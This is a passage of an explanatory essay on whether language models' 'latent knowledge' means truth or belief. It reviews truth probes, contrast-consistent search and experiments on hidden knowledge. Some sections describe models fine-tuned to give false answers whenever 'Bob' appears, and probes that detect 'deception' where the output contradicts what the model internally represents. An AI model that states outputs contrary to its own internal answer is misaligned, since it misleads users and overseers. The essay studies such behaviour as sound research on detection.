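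An agent believes p if p holds in every possible world (a complete way things might be) that the agent has not ruled out. Knowledge is defined the same way, except that the truth axiom requires that the agent never rule out the actual world. The consistency axiom requires only that at least one world remain, which need not be the actual one.

Suppose there are two worlds. Canberra is the capital of Australia in the actual one, and Sydney is the capital in the other. The Sydney model has ruled out the actual world. "Sydney is the capital" is true in the only world that remains, so the model believes it. "Sydney is not the capital" is false in that world, so the model does not also believe the negation, and its mistake involves no contradiction. Under the truth axiom, the actual world would have to remain, so "Sydney is the capital" would not be true in every remaining world and the model would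 not know it.

The truth axiom guarantees consistency, because if an agent knew both p and not-p, both would have to be true, which is impossible. The converse does not hold, as the Sydney model shows. Consistency is still hard for a real language model to satisfy, since it might affirm a claim in one phrasing and deny it in another.

The usual logic of belief also assumes that agents are right about what they themselves believe. A further result follows from this:

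$$B(Bp \rightarrow p).$$

The agent believes that if it believes p, then p is true. Only one world is compatible with the Sydney model's beliefs, and its belief about Sydney is correct in that world, so the belief does not look mistaken from the model's own point of view. This fits protagonist projection well. People in 1970 would have said that they knew what caused ulcers, and a storyteller who adopts their point of view also says that they "knew".

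Whether language models treat "know" as factive does not settle what researchers mean by the word. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) found in *Belief in the Machine* that the models of the time had no robust grasp that knowledge requires truth. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since May 2024 were on average 34.3 percent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and tended to correct the user instead. The models tested are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

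### Newell and the knowledge base

Unlike logicians, computer scientists did not reserve "knowledge" for truths. In *The Knowledge Level*, his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Newell (1980) tried to define the word as people in AI already used it. His definition rests on a "principle of rationality", by which an agent will choose an action if it knows the action would achieve something it wants. Knowledge is whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that this principle predicts its behavior.

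This definition does not mention truth, and it would work badly if it required truth. Suppose an agent wants to get a letter to the Australian Parliament and has a stored belief that Parliament is in Sydney. It addresses the letter to Sydney. To predict this, an observer has to ascribe to the agent the "knowledge" that a letter sent to Sydney will reach Parliament. That is false, so on the factive reading the agent has no such knowledge, and the observer cannot use the principle of rationality to predict where the letter will go.

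Accuracy does matter in Newell's account of how observers work out what an agent knows. They look at the environment they share with the agent, imagine having its goals, and see what they would do. This lets them predict the agent's behavior without modeling its internal processing, but the prediction is right only if the agent sees the situation roughly as they do. An observer who knows where the Australian Parliament is would expect the letter to go to Canberra. So the method works best on agents that are mostly right, even though the definition allows false knowledge.

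Newell writes that AI researchers take all knowledge to be "errorful" but still call their systems knowledge systems, keeping "belief" for cases where the lack of truth is the main point, such as political belief systems. He says that in philosophy's terms, AI deals only in belief systems, and that the rest of the world does not use "knowledge" as AI researchers do. This is good evidence that the non-factive sense was established among AI researchers by 1980, and that at least one leading researcher knew it was a specialist's sense.

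Newell explains the difference by saying that philosophers care about certainty, to which AI is generally indifferent. This is less convincing, because certainty and truth are separate requirements. Turri points out that "She knows that he will, although she doesn't know for certain" is a perfectly good sentence. Researchers could drop the certainty requirement and still reserve "knowledge" for what is true. Newell's definition gives a better reason for including errors, which is that an agent acts on its mistakes in the same way as on what it has right.

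The term "knowledge base", meaning the store of facts and rules that a program reasons from, follows the same usage. One of Newell's examples is MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s. He sees its main contribution as capturing the knowledge that medical experts used. If an expert supplied a mistaken rule, it went into the knowledge base with the others. An engineer who later found the mistake would say that the knowledge base contained an error, but would still count the rule as part of it.

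For a program that reasons by logic, a contradiction can do more damage than a single false entry. If the program's store wrongly lists Sydney as Australia's capital, the program gives wrong answers about the capital and anything that depends on it. If the store lists both Sydney and Canberra, and has the rule that a country has only one capital, it contradicts itself. As Newell notes, every proposition follows from an inconsistent set, and in general no finite amount of effort is sure to find the contradiction. Engineers therefore have a practical reason to care about consistency, which the logic of belief requires even though it does not require truth.

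It sounds normal to say that a knowledge base contains errors, partly because "knowledge base" is a noun phrase. "The knowledge base has the wrong capital for Australia" is ordinary English, but "The program knows that Sydney is the capital of Australia" describes the same entry and sounds as if the speaker is wrong about Australia. Some of Hazlett's more natural examples, such as "Everything he knows is wrong", also avoid stating a false claim after "knows that". "Latent knowledge" is a noun phrase too, so a researcher can use it in Newell's sense for years and not notice any conflict with the factive sense until they have to say what a mistaken model knows.

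## What a truth probe is trained to find

Burns and colleagues searched for a model's beliefs but scored their probe by how well its answers matched the truth. Researchers can also substitute truth for belief earlier, when they train a probe.

Many truth probes are supervised, meaning researchers fit them to statements labeled true or false. The main alternative, contrast-consistent search, uses no labels. It searches the activations for a pattern that has the logical properties of truth, for example one under which "yes" and "no" are never both the right answer to a question.

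### Probes fitted to labeled statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For most topics, they built the statements from a reference table. They used the row for hydrogen to write the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and took a number from another row to write the false statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They then followed the method from the first section, except that their probe was a small neural network instead of a linear classifier.

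The probe was always tested on a topic left out of its training, so it could not succeed just by learning facts about chemical elements, for example. At the best layer, its average accuracy was 71 percent for OPT-6.7b and 83 percent for LLaMA 2 7B. Guessing would give 50 percent, so something in the activations correlated with truth across topics. When the OPT probe was retrained on randomly shuffled labels, its accuracy on its own training statements fell from 86.4 percent to 62.5 percent, so the original result did not come from memorizing labels.

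Azaria and Mitchell describe the probe as determining which statements the model "believes" (their quotation marks), but the labels came from the reference tables. If the model had a wrong atomic number for some element, training would penalize the probe for reporting the model's view. Azaria and Mitchell tried to avoid such cases by choosing facts likely to be in the model's training data. This probably worked better for some topics than for others, since the LLaMA probe reached 92 percent accuracy on cities but only 69 percent on elements. They conjecture that the models' training data contained more about cities. If that is right, the model may have had no view about many of the elements, or a mistaken one, and we cannot tell which from the accuracy score.

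A further test used 245 statements that OPT-6.7b had generated. Human judges labeled 48.6 percent of them true, but the probe classified about 70 percent as true. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that the probe may classify any plausible sentence as true. The model could also have believed the false statements that the probe classified as true, in which case the probe was detecting the model's beliefs well but lost accuracy because it was scored against the human labels.

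Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, are more explicit about what their labels can establish. They too want to find out whether a model believes a statement, and fit their probes to whether the statement is true. They use statements so simple that the model very likely judges them correctly, such as the false statement "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They fit some probes by logistic regression, the method behind the formula in the first section, and others by the simpler method of subtracting averages.

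Marks and Tegmark took care to rule out the possibility that truth probes only measure how probable a text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. Across their negated statements about cities, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63. Probes fitted to tell probable from improbable text did worse than chance on datasets of this kind, so the model's activations must contain information about truth beyond the probability of the text. But Marks and Tegmark say they cannot distinguish truth from being "commonly believed", because all their statements were uncontroversial. For the same reason, they cannot distinguish truth from what the model believes.

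Researchers still use this method and describe the result as belief. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits what it calls "belief probes" to 1,600 statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets. It keeps the probe for a layer only if its AUROC on the training statements is at least 0.95, so it uses truth labels both to fit the probes and to select them. This does little harm on simple facts, because labels for what the model believes would be almost identical to truth labels.

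Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls complete agreement between two candidate labels "perfect aliasing". If the labels agree on every training example, fitting a probe to one is the same computation as fitting it to the other. Jayabahu's example is a game in which a model should tell the truth to allies and lie to rivals. With allies, the true answer is always the answer the game prescribes, so a probe fitted only on those cases might be tracking either. Likewise, if a model is right about every training statement, fitting a probe to truth produces the same probe as fitting it to the model's beliefs.

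Researchers could avoid this problem by labeling statements according to what the model believes, if they could find that out. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues note in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that no well-defined procedure exists for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or what they think the model knows.

### Contrast-consistent search

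For each yes-no question, Burns and colleagues write two texts, called a contrast pair. One gives the answer "yes" and the other gives the answer "no":

- x⁺: "Is Sydney the capital of Australia? Yes"
- x⁻: "Is Sydney the capital of Australia? No"

They run both texts through the model and save the activations, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻). The two texts differ in their last word, and also in that one is true and the other false. Only the second difference is of interest, so the next step, normalization, removes the first. It subtracts the average activations of all the "yes" texts, μ⁺, from each "yes" text, and does the same for the "no" texts:

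$$\tilde{\phi}(x^+) = \phi(x^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde{\phi}(x^-) = \phi(x^-) - \mu^-.$$

A linear probe then turns the normalized activations of each text into a number between 0 and 1. The aim is for this number, p(x⁺) or p(x⁻), to be the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Since there are no labels, the loss cannot count wrong answers, and instead has two parts that depend only on how the probe's outputs fit together:

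$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. On its own, it would allow a useless probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. The confidence loss discourages this, because it is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0. The total loss is the sum of both parts, averaged over all the questions. For the question about Sydney, some possible outputs give these losses:

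| p(x⁺), "yes" | p(x⁻), "no" | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows the answer the Sydney model would give. With p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0, the consistency loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0, and the confidence loss is min{1, 0}² = 0. The answer is false, but its loss is as low as that of the correct answer in the row above, because neither formula depends on which city is Australia's capital.

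Like the logic of belief from the previous section, this loss requires consistency but not truth. It also requires a definite answer. A coherent set of mistaken opinions can meet both requirements as well as a set of true statements can. The search is therefore better suited to finding beliefs than truths, even though Burns and colleagues describe their problem as answering every question correctly.

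The last two rows of the table also show why the method cannot determine which output means "true". Swapping the 1 and 0 that a probe outputs for each pair reverses every answer but leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues therefore needed the test labels to choose between the two versions.

One proposal for telling which of a probe's two groups is "true" without using labels relies on statements joined by "and" or "or". Suppose the probe puts "Sydney is the capital of Australia" in one group and "Lyon is the capital of France" in the other. If the groups stand for true and false, exactly one of these statements counts as true, so the statement that joins them with "and" should count as false. If the joined statement lands in the group with Lyon, that group must be "false" and the group with Sydney must be "true". Both statements are in fact false, but this is the right result for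 a model that believes the one about Sydney. The proposal therefore recovers the model's view, including its mistakes, provided that the model can work out how "and" affects a statement's truth.

### Other features with the same low loss

Burns and colleagues argue that few features in a language model besides truth would satisfy these consistency conditions. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, as far as the loss is concerned, any yes-or-no property of the questions will do. Let h be a rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question q, and define a probe by

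$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q).$$

The consistency loss is then [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = 0. The confidence loss is also zero, since either h(q) or 1 − h(q) is 0. The rule could be "answer yes if the question has an even number of letters", and both losses would still be zero.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem starts from any probe at all and any list of answers that someone might want from it. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the list, replace both of its outputs for that pair with 1 minus their value. An output of 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8. The new probe gives exactly the answers on the list and has the same loss as the original. (This holds for a corrected confidence loss that treats outputs near 1 in the same way as outputs near 0.)

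These theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, they do not show that a linear probe could compute these functions from a real model's activations or that training would lead to them. For example, a model may not represent the number of letters in a question. The theorems do show that a low loss is not enough to prove that a probe has found knowledge.

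To see what training finds in practice, researchers used film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Each contrast pair contained two copies of a review, one followed by the claim that its sentiment was positive and the other by the claim that it was negative. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the rest. They trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting weights. The probes classified sentiment well on the ordinary texts, but their accuracy fell to chance, 50 percent, on the altered ones. Many of them instead sorted the altered reviews by the added word, with 100 percent accuracy.

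It may seem odd that the extra word can mislead the probe, since it is the same in both texts of a pair, and the probe needs something that differs between them. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that a model can represent combinations of unrelated features. Suppose that one number in the activations is 1 when "positive" occurs with "Banana" or "negative" occurs with "Shed", and 0 otherwise. Among the "positive" texts, this number is 1 half of the time, so its average is 0.5, and the same is true of the "negative" texts. After normalization, the number is as follows:

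| Last word | "Positive" text | "Negative" text |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Shed | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The two texts in each pair now have opposite values. A probe that gives this number a large weight will be consistent and confident, and it will classify every review that ends in "Banana" as positive.

When Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B, a smaller model, contrast-consistent search had an average accuracy of 0.53 on sentiment. A supervised probe reached 0.94, so the activations did contain the sentiment. Grouping similar contrast pairs and normalizing each group separately raised the average accuracy of contrast-consistent search to 0.77. In the example, every "positive" text in the "Banana" group has the value 1, so subtracting the group's average leaves 0, which removes the distraction. They say the method does not help distinguish what a model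 knows from knowledge it simulates, such as a character's opinions.

Farquhar and colleagues had also tested characters, by inserting a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive" into each film review and choosing Alice's opinion at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, they had to repeat her opinion several times to get a similarly clear result. They caution that the probes may not have found a representation of Alice's opinion. A feature that detects whether the word in her sentence matches the word at the end of the text would produce the same result.

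In a subtler version, Alice sorts short texts by topic but always avoids the answer "company" because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt explains this and leaves her answer for the last text blank. Almost half of the probes trained by contrast-consistent search gave her wrong answer when that text was about a company, although they did well on other topics. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the random words, because Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce Farquhar and colleagues' results on this dataset with three different models.

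### Burns's list of truth-like features

In the post that accompanied the 2022 paper, Burns wrote that a language model might contain several "truth-like" features, all of which could satisfy the consistency conditions. A future superhuman model might represent what it takes to be true itself. If it were still trained to predict human text, it would presumably also represent what a human would say. It might even represent what a misaligned AI system would say. Burns guessed that the models of the time had only a feature that corresponded very roughly to what a human would say is true. If so, his method was recovering human opinion from those models.

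He expected the rivals to be few enough, perhaps between two and eight in total, for researchers to find them all and then pick out the model's own belief. One way to pick it out would be to ask questions too hard for any human. On these, the feature for what a human would say should be around 50 percent, while the feature for the model's own belief should be far from 50 percent.

Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Burns about how many sets of beliefs a model represents besides its own. Representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. Each of these sets could be consistent, so adding more consistency conditions would not single out the model's own beliefs. Burns thought that a model would have no reason to work out what a particular person, such as Bill Gates, would think of a statement unless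 the prompt mentioned that person. The experiments with Alice do not contradict this, since every prompt mentions her. But however many rival sets there are, his proposed test has a gap because it assumes that people are unsure about hard questions. Believers in astrology are confident about questions about the future whose answers nobody can know, so a feature that represents their beliefs would pass the test.

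Every candidate on Burns's list is an opinion that someone holds or might express, and any of them can be false. He aims to recover the model's own opinion, which is latent knowledge on the non-factive reading. On the factive reading, researchers would then have to determine which of the model's opinions are true, and they could not do that by checking for consistency.

### What 1,000 statements can show

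Suppose that a model has a definite view on each of 1,000 statements and is right about 900 of them. One probe matches the model's belief 95 percent of the time. It gives the right answer when it matches a correct belief, and also when it fails to match a mistaken one, so its accuracy against ground truth is

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86.$$

Another probe matches the truth 86 percent of the time, whatever the model believes. The two have the same overall accuracy, but their correct answers fall in different places:

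| Probe | Correct on the 900 statements the model has right | Correct on the 100 it has wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model's belief | 855 (95%) | 5 (5%) | 860 (86%) |
| Matches the truth | 774 (86%) | 86 (86%) | 860 (86%) |

The probes also differ on the 900 statements that the model gets right, scoring 95 percent and 86 percent. These scores do not show whether either probe tracks the truth or the model's answers, because the two are the same on these statements. Only the 100 statements that the model gets wrong show that the first probe tracks the model's answers rather than the truth.

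A researcher would not need all 100 statements. With only ten, the first probe should get about 0.5 right on average and the second between 8 and 9. Identifying statements the model is mistaken about is difficult because it requires some evidence of the model's view that does not come from the probe. Datasets of simple facts contain few such statements, if any, because their designers chose facts the model would get right.

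Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, built a test of this kind using the model's own judgment of whether an answer is correct. This judgment usually agrees with the facts, so Lu looked for cases where the two conflict: wrong answers that the model endorses and right answers that it rejects. Where the model was confident, standard probes often scored the endorsed wrong answers higher than the rejected right ones. They followed the model's judgment even though they were built from answers labeled correct or incorrect. Fitting a probe to the truth therefore does not guarantee that it will track the truth when the model is mistaken.

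If a probe has low accuracy on statements the model is mistaken about, that is strong evidence that the probe does not track truth, but weaker evidence that it reads belief. The falsehoods that models accept tend to be plausible, so a probe that measured plausibility would also get them wrong. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) similarly warns that its own truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

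### Does access to activations guarantee belief?

One objection is that this testing is unnecessary. When a probe classifies a new statement, its only input is the model's activations, so its output can reflect only what is already in the model. On this argument, a truth probe can detect only the model's beliefs, and any mistake is either the model's own or an error in detecting what the model believes.

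This view has some support, because a model can predict text better if it represents what it takes to be true. Azaria and Mitchell point out that a text that says the sun orbits the Earth is likely to go on to call this a misconception, so a model that registers the falsehood can better predict what comes next. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) reproduced the effect in a single-layer toy model. In its training data, true statements appeared alongside other true ones and false statements alongside other false ones. The model first memorized individual facts and then, over a longer period, learned to separate true from false statements along a linear direction, which improved its predictions. If a model like this had memorized Sydney as the capital of Australia, it would presumably place "Sydney is the capital" on the true side. A probe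 that found this direction would be detecting something much like a belief.

But the argument depends on the stronger premise that the model believes all the information in its activations, which is false. The activations include a number that registers whether "positive" goes with "Banana", and that number is not a belief about a film. Poulis and colleagues report that truth probes in early layers mainly capture whether a sentence is affirmative or negative. At layer 7, a direction for this property accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, while the general truth direction accounted for about 10 percent. A probe at that layer can do better than chance on some datasets by using the wording of the sentences, without detecting any belief about what they describe.

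A supervised probe can also combine pieces of information that the model never puts together. In the second section, a probe picked out Canberra by how often each city appears in text about parliaments, a pattern that the model itself did not use. Suppose now that the model always takes a country's largest city to be its capital, so that its activations register size as well as this pattern. The values here are invented:

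| City | Size | Appears near "parliament" | Probe's score: 2 × parliament − size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Istanbul | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Ankara | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Sydney | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Canberra | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

A researcher fits the probe to labeled statements about Turkey and other countries. Fitting to these labels produces weights that count "parliament" in a city's favor and size against it. The researcher then applies the probe to Australia, which was not in its training data, and it correctly picks Canberra. The model itself believes that the capital is Sydney, and no part of it subtracts a city's size. The probe used the model's information about Canberra, but the rule for turning that information into an answer came from the labels, which the researcher took from an atlas.

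Even when a model represents truth along a distinct direction, a trained probe can point in a different one. Marks and Tegmark show that logistic regression will tilt its weights away from the truth direction if doing so cancels out another feature that overlaps with it, because the tilted probe sorts the training statements better.

"The Geometry of Truth" tests whether a probe's direction influences a model's answers. While LLaMA-2-13B read false statements about the meanings of Spanish words, the researchers added the direction to its activations and measured how far its answer moved from "FALSE" toward "TRUE". A score of 0 means the change had no effect, and 1 means the model became as confident in "TRUE" as it is for true statements. Two of the probes were fitted to statements about cities and their negations, and they sorted the Spanish statements about equally well. However, the direction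 found by subtracting average activations scored 0.85, while the one from logistic regression scored 0.33. Equally accurate probes can therefore differ greatly in how much their directions influence the model's answers. Influence doesn't prove belief either, since a direction fitted to probable and improbable text scored 0.70 even though it was a poor guide to truth on many datasets.

The argument from access does establish a weaker claim, that if a probe is accurate on topics absent from its training data, the activations must contain information that correlates with the truth on those topics. Jayabahu similarly describes such results as showing what researchers can decode from a model, not what it believes or uses. The argument is somewhat stronger for contrast-consistent search, because the probe is trained without labels and the researcher's own knowledge is less likely to influence it.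 Even so, the search sorted film reviews by whether the prompt contained "Banana" or "Shed".

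## When the output is false but the model has the right answer

A model can give a false answer while holding the right one. Suppose a second model has Canberra stored as the capital of Australia and books flights there for people who want to visit Parliament. A user says the capital is surely Sydney, and the model agrees. It would be natural to say that this model knows the capital but failed to say so. The factive reading allows the word "knows" here because the stored answer is true.

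To find cases like this, researchers need a false output and evidence that the right answer is inside the model. A probe can provide that evidence, but it can also compute the right answer from information that the model never combines, like the probe that picked Canberra partly by giving larger cities lower scores. So each experiment raises the question of whether the model believed the right answer or only contained information that pointed to it.

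### Misleading prefixes

In 2022, Burns and colleagues tried to make models answer wrongly by beginning each prompt with a series of questions and wrong answers. They expected a model trained to imitate text to keep giving wrong answers, even if it "knew" better. With this prefix, the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. Their probe, trained by contrast-consistent search, scored 82.1 percent without the prefix and 83.8 percent with it.

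The probe used activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, the part that reads the input. When Burns and colleagues instead used activations from the decoder, the part that produces the output, the prefix lowered the probe's accuracy from 81.0 percent to 73.5 percent, almost as much as it lowered the model's own. The prefix therefore seems to have disrupted the later stages of the computation but not the earlier ones. The model may have computed the right answer in the encoder and failed to preserve it in the decoder. Or the encoder may have represented only information that pointed to the answer, which the probe used to reach it and the decoder did not.

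Burns and colleagues note in a footnote that prefixes with correct answers affected the models in much the same way as prefixes with wrong ones, so UnifiedQA was probably not copying the mistakes. They suggest that the prefix may have lowered accuracy because it was unlike the model's usual input. This weakens the result, because a model confused by an unusual prompt is a much less clear case of knowing the truth and outputting something else than a model that imitates errors despite having the right answer. The evidence also comes mainly from UnifiedQA, since the prefix had little effect on most of the other models they tested.

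### Alice's answers in Bob's prompts

Mallen and colleagues trained models to give false outputs reliably whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 fine-tuned models. In their main test, they trained probes only on easy questions in prompts containing "Alice", which called for correct answers, and applied them to hard questions in prompts containing "Bob".

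The best probe reached an average AUROC of 0.79 against the correct answers. For comparison, a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts scored 0.53, and one trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. Mallen and colleagues report how much of the gap between these two the best probe recovered:

$$\frac{0.79 - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53} \approx 0.76.$$

The paper's own figure, calculated from unrounded scores, is 75 percent. The best probe recovered 89 percent when it was trained and tested on questions of all difficulties. These results come from relatively early layers. Probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead of the right answer, much as the decoder probe did in UnifiedQA.

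Whether the model used the right answer depends on the kind of mistake it learned. In the addition task, the model needs something close to the true sum to recognize Bob's sum, whose first digit is one too high, so it probably computes the right answer first. In another task, the question is whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, and Bob says yes if its longitude is greater than zero. The model can produce Bob's answer without considering latitude. The best probe still recovered 92 percent of the gap on hemispheres, compared with 81 percent on addition, so the activations evidently contained the right answer even when the output did not require it. A person who is asked for a city's longitude still knows its latitude, and the model may likewise have believed the right answer, though its output doesn't show this.

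The reverse experiment makes it harder to call the right answer the model's belief. Mallen and colleagues trained probes to pick out Bob's answers in Bob's prompts and tested them in Alice's, where the model answered correctly. These probes did not follow the output either, and tended to keep picking out Bob's answers. So probes could read both answers in both kinds of prompt. A model could hardly believe both that a city is in the Northern Hemisphere and that it is not, so an answer is not the model's belief just because a probe can read it. Alice's answers count as knowledge in this experiment because they are correct.

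Before running the experiments, Mallen and colleagues considered a "chameleon" hypothesis that would give the right answer a special role. It holds that the model represents the truth, or the view of some typical character, in every context and then adjusts its output to suit the character in the prompt. A rival hypothesis holds that the model represents every character's answers in every context. The results of the reverse experiment fit the rival hypothesis better.

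### How confident the probe is

Some researchers took disagreement between probes and outputs as a sign that models lie. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined how confident the probes and the outputs were when they disagreed. It tested two very old models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. The probes were always more accurate than the outputs, but by very different amounts. With GPT-J, the probe scored 62.5 percent on general yes-no questions and the output 61.8 percent. On CREAK, a set of true and false claims, the probe scored 71.0 percent and the output 50.4 percent, which is close to guessing.

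Much of this advantage came from better calibration. A source is well calibrated if, for instance, about 70 percent of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are right. The probes were well calibrated on all three sets, while the outputs were poorly calibrated on two of them. Suppose that for one of the paper's example questions, "Is Sting a police officer?", the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the probe gives "no" a probability of 0.55 (these numbers are invented). Only the probe's answer counts as correct. But a credence of 0.55 only slightly favors "no", and few people would call it knowledge that Sting is not a police officer.

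Liu and colleagues use "confabulation" for cases in which the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. They reserve "deception", in quotation marks, for cases in which the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. The latter would best support talk of hidden knowledge, but they were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. Even the CREAK cases may mislead, because the researchers used a single prompt format and thought that a better one would probably change the results.

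On some questions the outputs were better than the probes. For GPT-J on science questions, a weighted average of probe and output reached 90.5 percent, compared with 88.6 percent for the probe alone and 84.1 percent for the output alone. Adding the output should have helped little if the probe had read the model's real view and the output had only distorted it. The probes had also been trained on labeled examples, and the models answered without any. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its outputs beat the original model's probe on two of the three sets, by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points.

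### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A comparison of single answers can depend heavily on how someone puts the question. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compare whole lists of possible answers instead. They define a model's knowledge of the answer to a question q as the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\big].$$

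Here Ω is the set of all pairs of a correct answer a and a plausible incorrect answer ã, S is a way of scoring answers with the model, and 𝟙 is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. K is the AUROC from the first section, computed for one question at a time. A model has "hidden knowledge" if an internal score, which can use the model's activations, gives a higher average K than every external score, which can use only the model's output probabilities.

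One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B produced these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
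| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model would most often answer "BMW". When asked about each answer in turn, it rated "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally likely to be correct. Only the probe ranked the right answer above the wrong one in all eight pairs.

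Gekhman and colleagues did this for about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, and drew 1,000 answers to each question from three models. The probe's average K exceeded the best external score's by 57 percent for Gemma, 48 percent for Mistral-7B and 14 percent for Llama-3-8B, or 40 percent on average. These are relative gaps, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 would count as 40 percent. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, the gap was 12.5 percent.

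On 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the right answer to the list by hand. On some of these questions, amounting to 9 percent of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues describe the model in such cases as perfectly knowing the answer.

The facts must have come from the model. The probe could not have used the people, books or companies in its training questions to answer the test questions, and classifiers that saw only the words of the questions and answers did no better than chance. The model still may not have put the facts together into a belief, because the probe learned from labels how to combine what it found. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe mostly on questions that the model answered correctly, so that the activations would probably contain information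 that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

K also doesn't measure how confident the probe is, because it depends only on the order of the scores. In the Volvo example K is 1, the highest possible value, yet the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080. Neither reaches one half, so a person with these credences would have a favorite guess but would not believe it.

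*Masked by Consensus* (2026) measures how much better a probe predicts whether a model answers correctly when it uses that model's own activations rather than a different model's. If both worked equally well, the probe might be detecting which questions are easy for models in general. This is less of a concern for Gekhman and colleagues' measure, because it compares answers to the same question.

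### Facts that a model has but does not use

A model that fails to give a fact in answer to one question may still give it in answer to another. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) uses only a model's outputs to separate the facts it "encodes" from the facts it "knows". A model encodes a fact if it can usually supply the missing piece when given the original Wikipedia passage up to that point. It knows the fact only if it can also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which run in the reverse direction. Someone who can finish a line of a song but cannot answer a question about the lyrics would encode the line but not know it.

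Of 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95 to 98 percent but failed to recall 25 to 33 percent unless they could reason before answering. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model encoded but could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out facts that seem accessible only through a model's internals. There is a stronger case that a model knows an answer it reaches by reasoning than one that only a probe can find, because the model has used the information itself.

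Models can also answer the relevant questions correctly and still make errors when they have to use the answers. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), each problem pairs a correct candidate with a wrong one, and two separate questions test the facts that decide between them. For a Claude model at a low setting, 60.66 percent of the errors occurred on problems for which it had answered both questions correctly. No probe is needed to show that the model had the facts, because it gave them when asked. It is less clear whether it believed them while choosing the wrong candidate.

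### A model that always answers "yes"

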